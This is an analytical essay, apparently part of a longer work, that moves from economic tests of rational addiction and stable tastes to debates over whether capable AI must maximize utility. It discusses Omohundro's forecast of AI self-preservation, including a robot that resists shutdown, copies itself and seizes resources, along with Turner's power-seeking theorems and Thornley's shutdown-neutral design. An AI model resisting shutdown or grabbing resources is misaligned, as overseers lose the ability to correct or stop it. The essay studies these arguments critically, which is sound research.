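Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, found that people tended to smoke more when past and future prices were lower, as the model implies. Smokers also responded almost twice as much to a price change in the long run as in the short run, so a higher cigarette tax raises considerably less extra money in the long run than at first.

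Researchers who tested the theory in this way usually estimated an equation of roughly this form:

smoking this year = constant + *a* × smoking last year + *b* × smoking next year + *c* × price this year.

If *a* is positive, past smoking encourages present smoking. They took a positive *b* as a sign that smokers look ahead.

Auld and Grootendorst (2004) applied the standard method to milk, eggs and oranges, and all three appeared to be rationally addictive. In their Canadian data, milk appeared more addictive than cigarettes. A country's milk consumption changes slowly, so consumption in the years before and after a given year predicts that year's consumption well, even though nobody thinks people plan their milk drinking around future cravings. In simulations, Auld and Grootendorst found that the method was likely to detect addiction in any series that changed slowly, or where even a little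 of the variation in price was a response to demand. They concluded that such data often could not be used to distinguish rational addiction from persistence in consumption.

Dragone and Raggi (2021), in *Resolving the milk addiction paradox*, blamed the equation and defended the theory. They pointed out that infinitely many paths of consumption satisfy it, and that all but one of them eventually explode. They derived a different equation for the remaining path, which includes last year's consumption and next year's price but leaves out next year's consumption. When they applied it to the same Canadian data, only cigarettes passed:

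| | Effect of next year's price | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | −0.140 | 0.015 |
| Milk | 0.285 | 0.169 |
| Eggs | 0.021 | 0.050 |
| Oranges | 0.136 | 0.120 |

Consumption of all four goods was persistent from year to year. The effect for cigarettes is about nine times its standard error, while the other three effects are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. This test gives much better evidence than the older equation could, because a good can fail it, as milk did. The test is still fairly permissive, since Dragone and Raggi would have accepted an effect in either direction. They say a positive effect could mean that people were stocking up before a price rise.

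Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi studied a case closer to the January announcement. In *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, they reported that the earlier support for the theory was very fragile. They then examined monthly cigarette data from periods when American states had passed a tax increase that had not yet taken effect, and found strong evidence that consumption fell in advance.

Smokers do seem to look ahead, but that doesn't mean they follow the consistent lifelong plan that Becker and Murphy describe. A smoker may plan every January to stop in July, then break her resolution every July. Gruber and Kőszegi built a version of the model with people like this, who always give extra weight to the present. Dragone and Raggi acknowledge that no sharp test can separate it from the original. The difference matters to governments setting cigarette taxes. If smokers follow a consistent plan, the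 best tax depends only on the harm they do to other people, but a smoker who keeps breaking her resolutions might welcome a higher one.

### Whether tastes stay the same

Other economists have tested more directly whether tastes change, by checking whether a single ranking of market goods fits many years of purchases. This test is stricter than Stigler and Becker's thesis requires, because they held only that tastes for enjoyment, health or distinction are constant. They expected people to change what they buy as their skills and knowledge change. A failure therefore doesn't refute their thesis, though a pass gives it some support.

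Spending data often pass tests for stable tastes, but some of these passes are weak evidence. Landsburg (1981) tested several sets of British data in *Taste Change in the United Kingdom, 1900-1955* and found that the tests had little power, because spending had grown so steadily that the budget lines rarely crossed.

Chalfant and Alston (1987) report Landsburg's observation in *Accounting for Changes in Tastes*, where they met the same difficulty in a study of meat. Americans and Australians were eating more chicken and less beef, and the industry blamed a new concern with health. Chalfant and Alston found that changes in prices and spending could explain the data from both countries with a stable ranking. They could reverse this result only by assuming a particular form for the demand equations. Beef had become more expensive and chicken cheaper in both countries. If people had turned against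 red meat for their health, they should also have eaten less pork, but pork consumption was roughly constant in the United States and rose in Australia. Burton and Young (1991), in *Non-Parametric Tests for Changes in Consumer Preferences for Meat in Great Britain*, found that British purchases of meat and fish since the 1960s also fitted stable preferences.

The comparison of pork in two countries is more persuasive than the formal pass because the health explanation implied something about pork that proved wrong.

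Tobacco gives the opposite result. Adams and colleagues studied British households between 1980 and 2000, when tobacco became much more expensive relative to other goods. They divided people aged 25 to 35 in 1980 into six groups by education and by the share of their budget spent on tobacco. They also adjusted for rising spending, which could otherwise have hidden a change in taste. Prices alone could not explain any group's purchases. Among light and moderate smokers, the more educated had turned further against tobacco. Among heavy smokers, they found no significant difference by education.

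They call this a change in taste. But people were also learning that smoking causes heart disease, and Stigler and Becker count knowledge as an input to production. In their example, berries are not food to someone who doesn't know whether they are poisonous. On their view, smokers always cared about their health and discovered that cigarettes harmed it more than they had thought. Adams and colleagues themselves compare a health campaign to a "taste-tax", because it has the same effect on purchases as a higher price. To decide between the two accounts, a researcher would have to check whether the people who learned about the danger were the ones who cut down. Adams and colleagues left that to later work.

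*De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (2014), by Utteeyo Dasgupta and colleagues (not the Dasgupta who wrote on the falsifiability of maximization), takes its title from Stigler and Becker's paper. It reports an experiment that randomly changed the opportunities open to some people and followed participants over time. Their attitudes to risk and competition were consistent with stable preferences that depend on a person's circumstances, but their confidence seemed to depend on past experience. At any one time, participants also differed considerably, which is a difficulty for the claim that tastes are similar. Stigler and Becker could attribute these differences to experiences before the experiment, but would need some evidence of what those experiences were.

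### Kreps's case for letting tastes change

In *Arguing About Tastes* (2023), David Kreps urges his fellow economists to give up Stigler and Becker's 1977 rule. His main concern is intrinsic motivation, which includes enjoying a task for its own sake, caring about someone else's welfare and following a norm because one accepts it. He argues that prices and penalties can change such motives.

Suppose a library relies on its members' sense of duty to return books on time, then introduces a fine of ten cents a day. An economist who looks only at prices will expect fewer late returns, because lateness now costs money. But late returns may increase if members start to think of the fine as a fee for keeping books longer. Kreps's own example is a lecture he gave at the invitation of Joseph Stiglitz. In a simple model, Stiglitz gets the best lecture by offering a fee and threatening a penalty. Hardly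 anyone threatens a guest speaker with a penalty, and Kreps suggests the reason is that the threat would weaken the speaker's wish to do well.

These cases count against the simplest version of Stigler and Becker's rule, in which the economist considers only market prices. A follower of theirs could reply that a clear conscience is something people produce, and that the fine made it easier to produce. Kreps complains that Becker's approach relies too heavily on variables that nobody can observe, and a clear conscience is one of them.

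But Kreps may need such variables too. In his 2025 review of Kreps's *Arguing About Tastes*, Grüne-Yanoff is persuaded that economists need to explain changes in motivation, but less persuaded by how Kreps proposes to do it. Kreps describes a person whose utility depends on whether she currently thinks of herself as, say, an employee or a parent. Grüne-Yanoff points out that this looks much like Becker's method, since the utility function stays fixed while a variable in it changes. He adds that one can't tell from choices alone whether someone follows a norm because she accepts it or because she expects a favour in return. She may expect a favour even when the experimenter has made one impossible.

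Donaldson and Selden (1981), in *A Note on the Recoverability and Uniqueness of Changing Tastes*, showed mathematically that an observer of a person's purchases can neither confirm nor refute the general claim that her tastes are changing unless he greatly narrows the range of preferences she might have. Kreps therefore has to say which motives change, when, and by how much, just as Stigler and Becker have to say what happens to consumption capital.

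### How a fixed function can fail

Stigler and Becker had a partial answer to the charge that their approach could fit any behavior. In a footnote, they observed that an economist can estimate *e* from how people respond when the market price of an input changes, without having to infer it from the growth of the addiction he wants to explain.

Take the heroin user again, still ignoring the effect of her plans for the future. Suppose the street price of heroin rises by 10% and users whose tolerance has not changed take about 5% less, which implies an *e* of about 0.5. Suppose doctors also find that after a year of use, people need twice the dose for the same effect. If the street price is back where it was, the shadow price of euphoria has doubled. The economist must then predict that use has risen by about 41% over the year, because he has nothing left to adjust. If users take twice as much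 heroin as before, or no more than before, this utility function is wrong.

He could respond that the users were also thinking about the future, or that something else in their lives had changed, and he might be right. But he would then have to measure that as well, or use it to predict something new, and he could no longer choose *e* to suit the result.

He can likewise test the claim that tastes are similar by estimating *e* from one group of users and using it to predict another group's behavior. If he has to estimate a new *e* for every group, their tastes differ, at least as he has described them. Stigler and Becker said they would welcome an explanation, from any discipline, of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

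## The claim that capable AI must maximize, and what Popper's and Boland's defences do for it

Economists can test a utility function for heroin users by observing heroin users, but some writers on AI have used utility maximization to forecast what systems would do before anyone had built them. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. He said such systems will improve themselves, express their goals as utility functions, guard those functions against change, protect themselves and acquire resources.

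In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro applied this to a chess-playing robot. Unless its designers are very careful, he said, it will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, and more energy and matter would help it with almost any goal. He based the step from goals to utility functions on the expected utility theorem, which he took to mean that any agent must behave as if it maximizes expected utility or be open to exploitation, losing resources and getting nothing it values in return.

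If this reasoning works, knowing only that a machine maximizes expected utility tells us something alarming about it. But a utility function can also be fitted to a stone rolling downhill, and a stone doesn't try to take resources.

### The coherence argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, set out the case for expected utility in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Combined with Omohundro's drives, it gives the following argument:

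1. If a system's choices do not maximize expected utility under any utility function, then in some situations it will end up worse off by its own lights.
2. A sufficiently capable system will not do this, or at least not in ways that people could notice.
3. So a sufficiently capable system will look to us like an expected-utility maximizer.
4. Expected-utility maximizers protect themselves and gather resources.
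5. So a sufficiently capable system will protect itself and gather resources.

The usual argument for the first step uses a money pump, a series of trades that someone with inconsistent preferences accepts one by one and that leaves her poorer. Yudkowsky's example uses pizza toppings, but Ann's drinks work just as well. Suppose she really prefers coffee to tea, tea to water and water to coffee, and she has a cup of tea. She pays a penny to swap it for coffee, then swaps the coffee for water and the water for tea, both for free. She now has tea again and one penny less.

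A defender can no longer explain her cycle by saying that she is indifferent between the drinks, because she paid for one of the swaps. The penny can stand for anything she values, such as the time she spends swapping cups. The argument doesn't depend on which drink she likes best, since any of the six strict rankings would have protected her.

Yudkowsky noted that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, so even a very capable system may fall short of it. But he thought people would be unable to spot the remaining mistakes, so they might do well to think of the system as if it had a consistent ranking. He also acknowledged that his examples were intuitive illustrations, not proofs.

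### Shah's construction

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the third step says nothing about behaviour, because every system already looks like an expected-utility maximizer. Take any system and suppose we know its policy, meaning what it would do after every possible history of events. Then define

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the system would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

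The system gets 1 at every step, the most it can get, so its policy maximizes *U*. This is the 1-and-0 rule that a defender applied to Ann's three-day record, extended to situations that never arise. Shah's examples include a robot that twitches and a system that always picks the option labelled "A".

The construction needs a small change if a system's actions can end its run. Suppose a robot twitches in a fixed pattern that takes it over the edge of a table at the third step, so that it collects a total of 3. If it had kept still at the second step, missed the edge and then followed its policy for another 98 steps, it would have collected 1 + 0 + 98 = 99. So the robot does not maximize the total of *U*. Someone who had used the construction in an earlier paper pointed this out and suggested that the function should give 0 for ever after the first departure from the policy. Keeping still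 at the second step would then earn only 1, less than the 3 earned by falling off the table.

A robot that maximizes the unrepaired function would take care to stay on the table, while one that maximizes the repaired function twitches straight off. Both are utility functions, so we can't tell whether a robot will protect itself just from knowing that it maximizes a utility function.

Shah's function also gets rid of the money pump. Omohundro's example was an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, so it wastes time and energy driving in circles. If utility can depend on the whole history, the agent may simply like the round trip. Katja Grace disputes what people have concluded from Shah's objection, but she gives a similar example in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She imagines an airline boasting that it has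 money-pumped a passenger who paid to fly to Paris and then paid to fly home, when the passenger wanted to spend some time in Paris.

Shah did not conclude that advanced AI would be safe, because he thought people would probably build goal-directed systems, which consistently do whatever makes certain outcomes more likely. He based this on what people want from AI, and denied that a theorem about consistency could establish it. Omohundro had assumed that intelligent systems have goals, since he defined an intelligent system as one that is trying to accomplish some goal. Some readers think Yudkowsky assumed this too, and meant only that a system with goals should pursue them by maximizing expected utility. Shah replied that many people had still come away believing that intelligence alone implied goals.

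### Naming the outcomes beforehand

One way to answer Shah is to rule out functions like his by specifying in advance which resources or outcomes the utility function ranks. In an example from Yudkowsky's essay, Robert runs a hospital with a budget of $100 million and cares only about the number of lives he saves. For $100,000 he could buy a dialysis machine that will save three people, and for $1 million he could buy a liver that will save one. If he buys the liver and turns down the machine, he could save more lives by buying the machine instead. If no reallocation of his budget would save more lives, his spending fits a single price per life, even if he has never thought of one. The exception is options that cost more than what is left of his budget.

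This claim could be false of Robert, and an auditor could show it. The auditor knows what Robert is spending and what he is trying to save, much as the researchers who tested GARP knew which goods people were buying and assumed that they wanted more. Defenders of coherence arguments have pointed out that limited resources are everywhere, and even a bacterium swimming in search of food has to use its energy efficiently. If we suppose that it does, we can work out how it should swim, and may find that it swims differently. Shah accepted this for particular systems, but objected to the general argument, which specifies no resource.

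In 2019 Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, examined whether specifying what utility depends on could repair the general argument. Suppose a traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. She has spent $150 to end up where she started, which is a loss if her utility depends only on the state of the world at each moment. But if it depends on the whole course of events, she may have enjoyed the tour enough to justify the expense.

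Ngo found that limiting utility to momentary states excludes reasonable goals. An author may hope that at least one person will read her book in each of the next thousand years, but the state of the world in the final year may contain no record of whether anyone read it earlier. A musician who wants to play a whole song would not be satisfied with playing only the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest.

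Even the restriction to states does not show that the traveller is inconsistent. She returns to San Francisco older, perhaps sunburnt, and with memories of the trip, so she never returns to exactly the same state. We can call her inconsistent only if we ignore those differences. Ngo concluded that coherence excludes something only when it is defined relative to distinctions that humans consider important. The theorems do not specify which distinctions those are, or establish that an AI system will share them.

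Dasgupta and colleagues faced the same difficulty with the guest and the last apple. One proposal in the AI debate resembles Broome's rule for telling outcomes apart, but it relies on what matters to somebody rather than on what is rational. It would count two courses of events as the same outcome unless some process that shapes the world, such as a developer improving a product, is likely to distinguish between them. No developer cares whether a robot twitches in one random pattern or another, so under this rule no utility function could reward only the pattern that occurred. This gives some content to the claim that capable AI must maximize. But that content comes from what developers and competitors care about, so anyone who uses the claim to forecast an AI system's behaviour has to find out what they care about.

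### What the system actually prefers

Grace answers Shah differently. She grants that an observer can make any behaviour look consistent, but says that coherence also depends on the preferences and beliefs the system actually has. She describes a program called Assistant-Bot that agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later saves $1 a week by accepting a deal that limits the user to evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less than the original $5 membership included.

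Perhaps Assistant-Bot prefers this sequence of purchases, or just likes agreeing to things. But suppose it wants both a good membership and to save its user's money, and weighs the two differently in each comparison. Then it is wasting money it would rather keep, and has a reason to change. Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both couples are behaving identically now, but we expect the second to drive off eventually.

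Grace also objects that Shah argued about what coherence logically implies, when forecasters need to know what it makes likely. A system that starts with inconsistent preferences about red and blue balls will probably end up with a steady rate of exchange between them, and is much less likely to end up wanting one long, arbitrary sequence of red and blue purchases. She guesses that becoming more coherent usually makes a system more goal-directed too, because a system that stops working against itself has more effect on the world.

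Hausman likewise treats preferences as real states that cause behaviour, but he can rely on our ordinary knowledge of what people want and believe. Ngo doubted that anybody has comparable knowledge of AI systems, or can say what it would mean for a real system to be a coherent maximizer. He noted that Grace explained a preference inside a system by the system's tendency to bring about certain outcomes, which is a fact about behaviour.

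Ngo thought that utility functions gave little help in understanding how an AI system's goals arise from its concepts and desires, and compared expected utility to health points in a computer game. A character dies when its points run out, and somebody could prove theorems about the best way to use them. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, and a points system might help doctors decide whom to treat first. But an engineer who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about how livers work.

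His objection does not refute Grace, because the quarrelling couple in the car have a conflict whether or not anyone can define "preference" precisely. But the objection does mean that we cannot yet look inside an arbitrary system, identify its preferences and work out which way it will change.

### How the pressure compares with selection among firms

Grace describes three ways in which incoherence might lead to change. The system may reform itself, its makers may reform it, or it may lose out to more coherent competitors. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, lists four conditions that must hold before a system will reform itself: it can detect the inconsistency, the likely loss is large enough to matter to it, it responds to that loss by becoming more consistent, and it can alter its own preferences.

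These conditions line up fairly well with the ones economists need before they can argue that bankruptcy makes firms efficient:

| | Firms | A system that reforms itself | Developers training a system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | Some baker has a better oven | It notices the inconsistency and finds an alternative | Training tries out different behaviour |
| Persistence | Successful firms keep their methods | It can change its preferences and keep the change | Training alters the system, so changes last |
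| A stable environment | What paid last year still pays | Losses are likely and large enough to be worth preventing | Later situations resemble those in training |
| A specified quantity | Profit | It counts lost money or time as a loss | The score that developers assign |

The last condition is the hardest to take for granted for a system that reforms itself. AI Impacts mentions that a system might notice it is losing money through a series of exchanges, each of which it considers good, and infer that losing money is good. Whether Assistant-Bot has lost anything depends on what it prefers, whereas an economist can observe a bakery's losses without asking what the baker wants.

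The pressure may also leave a system far from fully consistent. In Alchian's account, firms need only make some profit to survive, not the largest possible. Similarly, a system need only remove the inconsistencies that are causing it losses. Ann could defeat the money pump by refusing to swap drinks more than once a day, even though her preferences would still be circular.

Omohundro recognized this limit. He said that rivals and predators put pressure only on the weaknesses they are currently exploiting. He thought a self-improving system would go further, because it could examine its own structure and remove every weakness it might have, unless doing so took too many resources. But it would do so only if it already cared about losing resources, just as the baker who bought a better oven in time already wanted to stay in business.

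More recently, defenders of the coherence argument have relied on a claim about training. When developers train a system by scoring its results, a system that keeps returning to where it started wastes effort and scores worse, so training should remove whatever makes it do so. On this view, nobody needs to worry about systems that prefer some arbitrary history of circular trades, because training would eliminate them. Critics have accepted that this argument is valid, and some of them strongly expect powerful AI systems to have preferences mainly about outcomes. But they point out that the argument depends on a premise about how developers train AI, which does not follow from the coherence theorems.

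Training satisfies the conditions in the table better than self-reform does. Its changes last, unlike those of the bakeries that chose their ovens afresh each January, and developers specify the score. But developers select for high scores only in the situations they use, just as repeated betting selected for gamblers who avoided ruin rather than those who maximized expected returns. A system can avoid cyclic choices in all of those situations without having a single ranking that covers all other situations.

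Grace does not conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed. She says nobody knows how strong the pressure is, and that it has not made humans consistent in hundreds of thousands of years.

### Whether inconsistency has to be costly

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked the first step of the argument. He found that none of the theorems people had cited states that a system must maximize expected utility or else risk ending up worse off by its own standards. The best-known theorem, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s, states only that preferences fit an expected-utility function if and only if they are complete, transitive, independent and continuous. "Dutch book" arguments do describe sets of bets that guarantee a loss, but they restrict a person's degrees of belief, not her preferences. The "complete class theorem", which Yudkowsky thought was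 the real argument for expected utility, assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

Thornley concentrated on completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its lost wedding album. If it were indifferent between them, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. But if it still has no preference after the dollar is added, its preferences are incomplete and no utility function represents them.

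An agent with a gap could avoid being money-pumped by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Suppose it starts with the egg and the dollar and swaps them for the album. Its preferences would also allow it to swap the album for the egg alone, which would complete the money pump and leave it a dollar poorer. Under the rule, it refuses this second swap because it has already turned down the egg with the dollar. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred the egg to the album. Thornley proved that this rule protects an agent from every money pump of this kind, and never requires it to act against its preferences, if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades on offer and its own later choices.

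Critics replied that real agents do not know in advance which trades they will meet. Thornley answered that a loss in such cases can be blamed on ignorance rather than on the preferences. Shah agreed that the theorems assume completeness, but thought it unfair to call this an error, since anyone who puts a theorem into plain English leaves some assumptions out. He regarded the point about completeness as a version of his own objection, because both object that the theorems assume a system has preferences in the first place. He also offered a short theorem that if a system can name a price for moving between any two situations, and nobody can pump money from it, then its preferences contain no cycle of three. Thornley accepted this, but pointed out that having no cycles is a much weaker condition than maximizing expected utility.

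The philosopher Adam Bales agrees in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) that we can't infer that an AI will maximize expected utility from the premise that it will avoid exploitation. He thinks we can still learn something about how to model advanced AI from the way the argument fails.

In 2025, Thornley used preference gaps in a proposal for AI systems that do not resist being shut down. He suggested training a system to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. It might prefer earning $10 to earning $5 before a shutdown at noon, but would have no preference between a shutdown at noon and one at midnight. He proved that, under some further conditions, such a system maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. It would therefore have no reason to give anything up to delay shutdown. If developers can build such a system, it will be a very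 good maximizer in one sense and still lack one of Omohundro's drives.

In 2026 the argument moved to independence, the condition that lets economists multiply utilities by probabilities. Yudkowsky had defended it with a version of a famous experiment by the economist Maurice Allais:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 90% chance of $5 million |
| Second choice | 50% chance of $1 million | 45% chance of $5 million |

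Most people choose A the first time and B the second. No utility function fits both choices. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice requires *u*($1m) > 0.9*u*($5m). The second choice requires 0.45*u*($5m) > 0.5*u*($1m), and doubling both sides gives 0.9*u*($5m) > *u*($1m).

Yudkowsky turned this into a loss by imagining a switch set to A and a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the player gets nothing, and if it lands tails, she gets the option from the first choice that the switch shows. Before the toss she faces the second choice, so she pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin then lands tails, she faces the first choice and pays another penny to move the switch back to A.

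She loses the second penny only because she reconsiders. If she decides before the toss to take B and sticks to her decision, nobody can use her as a money pump, even though her preferences violate independence. Some writers therefore think that rational agents may violate independence. Others object that once the coin lands tails she prefers the certain million, so sticking to her plan means acting against her preference at that point. Writers have also found it hard to agree on what would count as a violation. If winning nothing is worse when she could have had a million for certain, then "nothing, with regret" and "nothing" are different outcomes, and her choices may be consistent with independence.

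### Popper's advice applied to AI

Popper and Boland developed their defences for economics, so applying them to AI is an inference from their arguments. Popper's defence is easy to apply to AI as advice on building models. We assume that a system acts appropriately to its situation, and put everything of interest into our description of its aims, information and options.

Critics of Omohundro have remarked that chess programs now play far better than any human being, and yet do not try to close other programs to get more of the computer's power. A follower of Popper could explain this without denying that chess programs maximize:

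| | An ordinary chess program | The robot in Omohundro's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | To win the game on the board | To win as many games as possible |
| Information | The position of the pieces | Also that people can unplug it |
| Options | Legal moves | Also copying itself and obstructing people |
| Appropriate action | A strong move | Stopping anyone who tries to unplug it |

Both columns assume appropriate action, so that assumption cannot be what makes the robot dangerous. The danger comes from what the other rows describe, and we have to find out which column fits a particular system. If a designer gave the robot a different aim, such as playing well until somebody switches it off, the same assumption would lead to a different forecast.

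Some dangerous behaviour may not depend on aims. In the debate over Shah's argument, someone described how a chess program might come to shut down other programs without representing them. A program that searches very widely early in a game may use up the computer's memory. The operating system then closes other programs to free some, which lets the chess program search further and win more often, so training reinforces the wide search. This hypothetical case resembles Becker's households, whose purchases changed because of their budgets. A programmer could foresee the shutdowns by studying how the computer manages memory, and could prevent them by capping the program's memory.

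Popper also advised researchers to blame the model, never the principle, when a prediction fails. Suppose Omohundro's robot lets someone unplug it. Popper's follower would ask whether the robot failed to notice, could not prevent it, or did not mind. Those are useful questions, and researchers could check each answer by changing what the robot knows or can do. But a researcher who always keeps the principle will never conclude that the robot had no stable aim, a possibility that Ngo's doubt leaves open. And because Popper's follower would have kept the principle whatever the robot did, the robot's behaviour provides no evidence for the principle.

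### What Boland's defence leaves the forecaster

Boland's claim survived criticism when read to mean that a decision-maker's choices fit a single ranking of the options as she sees them. The same claim about an AI system need not be a tautology, because the system may choose erratically among options that it distinguishes, as Grace supposed Assistant-Bot did. But it may be impossible to prove from the system's behaviour that it chooses this way.

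Boland thought that researchers may reasonably treat such a claim as beyond question. An AI researcher who assumes that a puzzling system is maximizing something will look for a quantity that explains its odd choices, and may find one they can test. The assumption can therefore guide research even if it rules out no behaviour.

A forecaster needs more than this. If "it maximizes something" allows functions like Shah's, it is true even of the robot that twitches off the table. If resistance to shutdown followed from that premise alone, the twitching robot would resist shutdown too. If a forecaster reaches Omohundro's conclusion by adding other premises, those premises are enough on their own, because a tautology adds nothing to an argument.

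The claim may instead be Boland's, that there is some real ranking which nobody has identified. That claim can help a forecaster only when combined with a premise about what the ranking contains, much as chemists needed Bohr's theory before they could find element 72. A forecaster who knows only that a system has some ranking cannot tell whether the system prefers to keep running, prefers to stop or has no preference between the two.

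Some researchers have tried to supply the missing premise mathematically. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares proved a theorem about systems that use up whatever resources they can reach. The theorem assumes that the extra resources would let the system achieve strictly more utility, which is not true of the twitching robot. Alex Turner showed that for most reward functions that give each state of the world a randomly chosen value, a sufficiently far-sighted system's best policy tends to keep many possible final states within reach. Being switched off usually leaves only one, so such a system would have a reason to avoid it.

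Turner acknowledged that his result does not cover every maximizer, since some reward functions make twitching or doing nothing the best policy. The result also depends on attaching rewards to states. Shah's construction allows functions of whole histories, and if we chose among these at random, a typical one would favour some arbitrary sequence of actions. Developers, moreover, do not choose rewards at random. Turner thought this mattered little because his theorems still describe the pressures on a system that optimizes, but a forecaster applying them to a particular system has to show that its rewards are typical in the relevant way.

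## Fixing in advance what an AI system is said to maximize

A forecaster who can name a system's utility function before observing its behaviour need not argue about which rewards are typical. Stigler and Becker's rule for explaining people's behaviour is easy to apply to AI. The forecaster states the function, keeps it the same in every situation, and explains differences in behaviour by differences in what the system knows, what it can do and what limits it.

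Suppose a chess program's utility function gives 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. One copy has a second for each move and another has a minute, so they often play different moves. We can explain the difference by their time limits, without supposing that they have different goals. This explanation also rules out the program doing steadily worse against the same opponent when it has more time. If that happened, we would have to give up either the utility function or our account of what the program can do with a minute.

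### The same tastes under different prompts

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are harder to treat this way because their output depends so heavily on the prompt, the text they respond to. The same model will recommend different investments to a cautious retired couple than to a gambler. A follower of Stigler and Becker can say that the model has one utility function, which ranks recommendations by how well they suit the person asking, and that the two prompts contained different information about who was asking. Someone else can say that each prompt gives the model new tastes.

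Both accounts fit the two recommendations, but only the first implies that the advice should be the same when two prompts describe the same couple in different words or list the same funds in a different order. The single function also has to be more specific than "give the response that the prompt calls for", which rules nothing out if we learn what a prompt called for only by reading the response.

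Training can change anything about a model, including whatever we would call its tastes. So although one could try to explain differences between models by their training, as Stigler and Becker explained differences between people by past experience, we have no reason to assume that two models trained differently share a utility function. We can test whether they do by fitting a function to one model's choices and using it to predict the other's.

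### Why behaviour does not supply the function

Researchers who do not know a system's utility function might try to infer it from behaviour and then hold it fixed. Engineers have studied a version of this problem since Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* in 2000. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to behave in ways that earn a reward. Researchers using the inverse method observe behaviour and try to infer the reward from it.

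Ng and Russell characterized all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, these functions always include a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal because all policies earn the same. This is the constant utility that a defender used to explain Ann's cycle. To choose among the reward functions, Ng and Russell looked for the one under which the observed policy most outperforms the alternatives. That rule is sensible, but it comes from the researcher rather than from the observed behaviour.

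They also assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They described an agent by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which is whatever turns the reward function into a policy, including any biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy, *p*(*R*), and many pairs produce the same one. For our chess program, they include:

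| What earns reward | How the program chooses |
|---|---|
| Winning | It picks moves that serve this aim well |
| Losing | It picks moves that serve this aim as badly as possible |
| Making exactly the moves it makes | It takes whichever move has the highest immediate reward |
| Nothing | It makes these moves whatever the reward is |

The program plays the same moves in every row, so watching more games would not help tell the rows apart. Armstrong and Mindermann supposed that the observer already knew the whole policy, and proved that for any reward function, some planner would produce that policy. The third row is Shah's construction.

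Preferring the simplest pair, as scientists prefer simple theories, does not favor a sensible account of a person. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the pair. Any such program needs only one short extra instruction to generate the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The pairs in the last two rows consist of little more than the policy, so they are close to the simplest possible. A sensible account is longer, because it has to separate what the person wants from her mistakes, and the policy does not contain that separation. The pair in the second row is about as simple as the pair in the first, because two minus signs turn one into the other.

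Part of this argument is informal. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann argued only that their conclusion holds for reasonable languages, which have no settled definition. Still, a researcher who chose a language because it gave the right answer would already have to know that answer.

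Popper's rationality principle, applied here as the assumption that the program acts appropriately to its aims, rules out the hypothesis that the program wants to lose. It does not rule out a reward of zero or a reward for making exactly these moves, because the moves are appropriate under either one. To exclude those, we have to restrict the reward function too.

### What a standard reward cannot express

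Researchers in reinforcement learning often work with the reward hypothesis, the idea that everything we mean by goals can be thought of as maximizing the expected total of some numerical reward. This is close to Boland's "there is something they maximize", and it is just as hard to assess until somebody specifies what the reward may depend on. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, examined the standard kind, a Markov reward, which depends on the current state and action but not on what happened earlier.

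They imagined a designer who finds some policies acceptable and others not. A reward expresses her task if all the acceptable policies earn the same total and every other policy earns less. They proved that, for some tasks, no Markov reward does this. One such task is for a robot on a grid to keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is, when the state records only the robot's position.

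A smaller task shows why. Suppose that a robot goes back and forth between two rooms and presses a red or a blue button in each, always the same one in a given room. The designer wants it to use a different colour in each room. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be what it earns in the two rooms, and suppose that both acceptable policies earn the highest possible total, *M*:

*r*₁(red) + *r*₂(blue) = *M*

*r*₁(blue) + *r*₂(red) = *M*.

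Adding these and regrouping gives

[*r*₁(red) + *r*₂(red)] + [*r*₁(blue) + *r*₂(blue)] = 2*M*.

The brackets contain the totals for the two unacceptable policies, red in both rooms and blue in both rooms. Neither total can exceed *M*, so both must equal it. Any reward that makes the acceptable policies best therefore makes the unacceptable ones best too.

Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward. So once the form of the reward is fixed, the claim that a reward can express every task is false, and therefore not a tautology.

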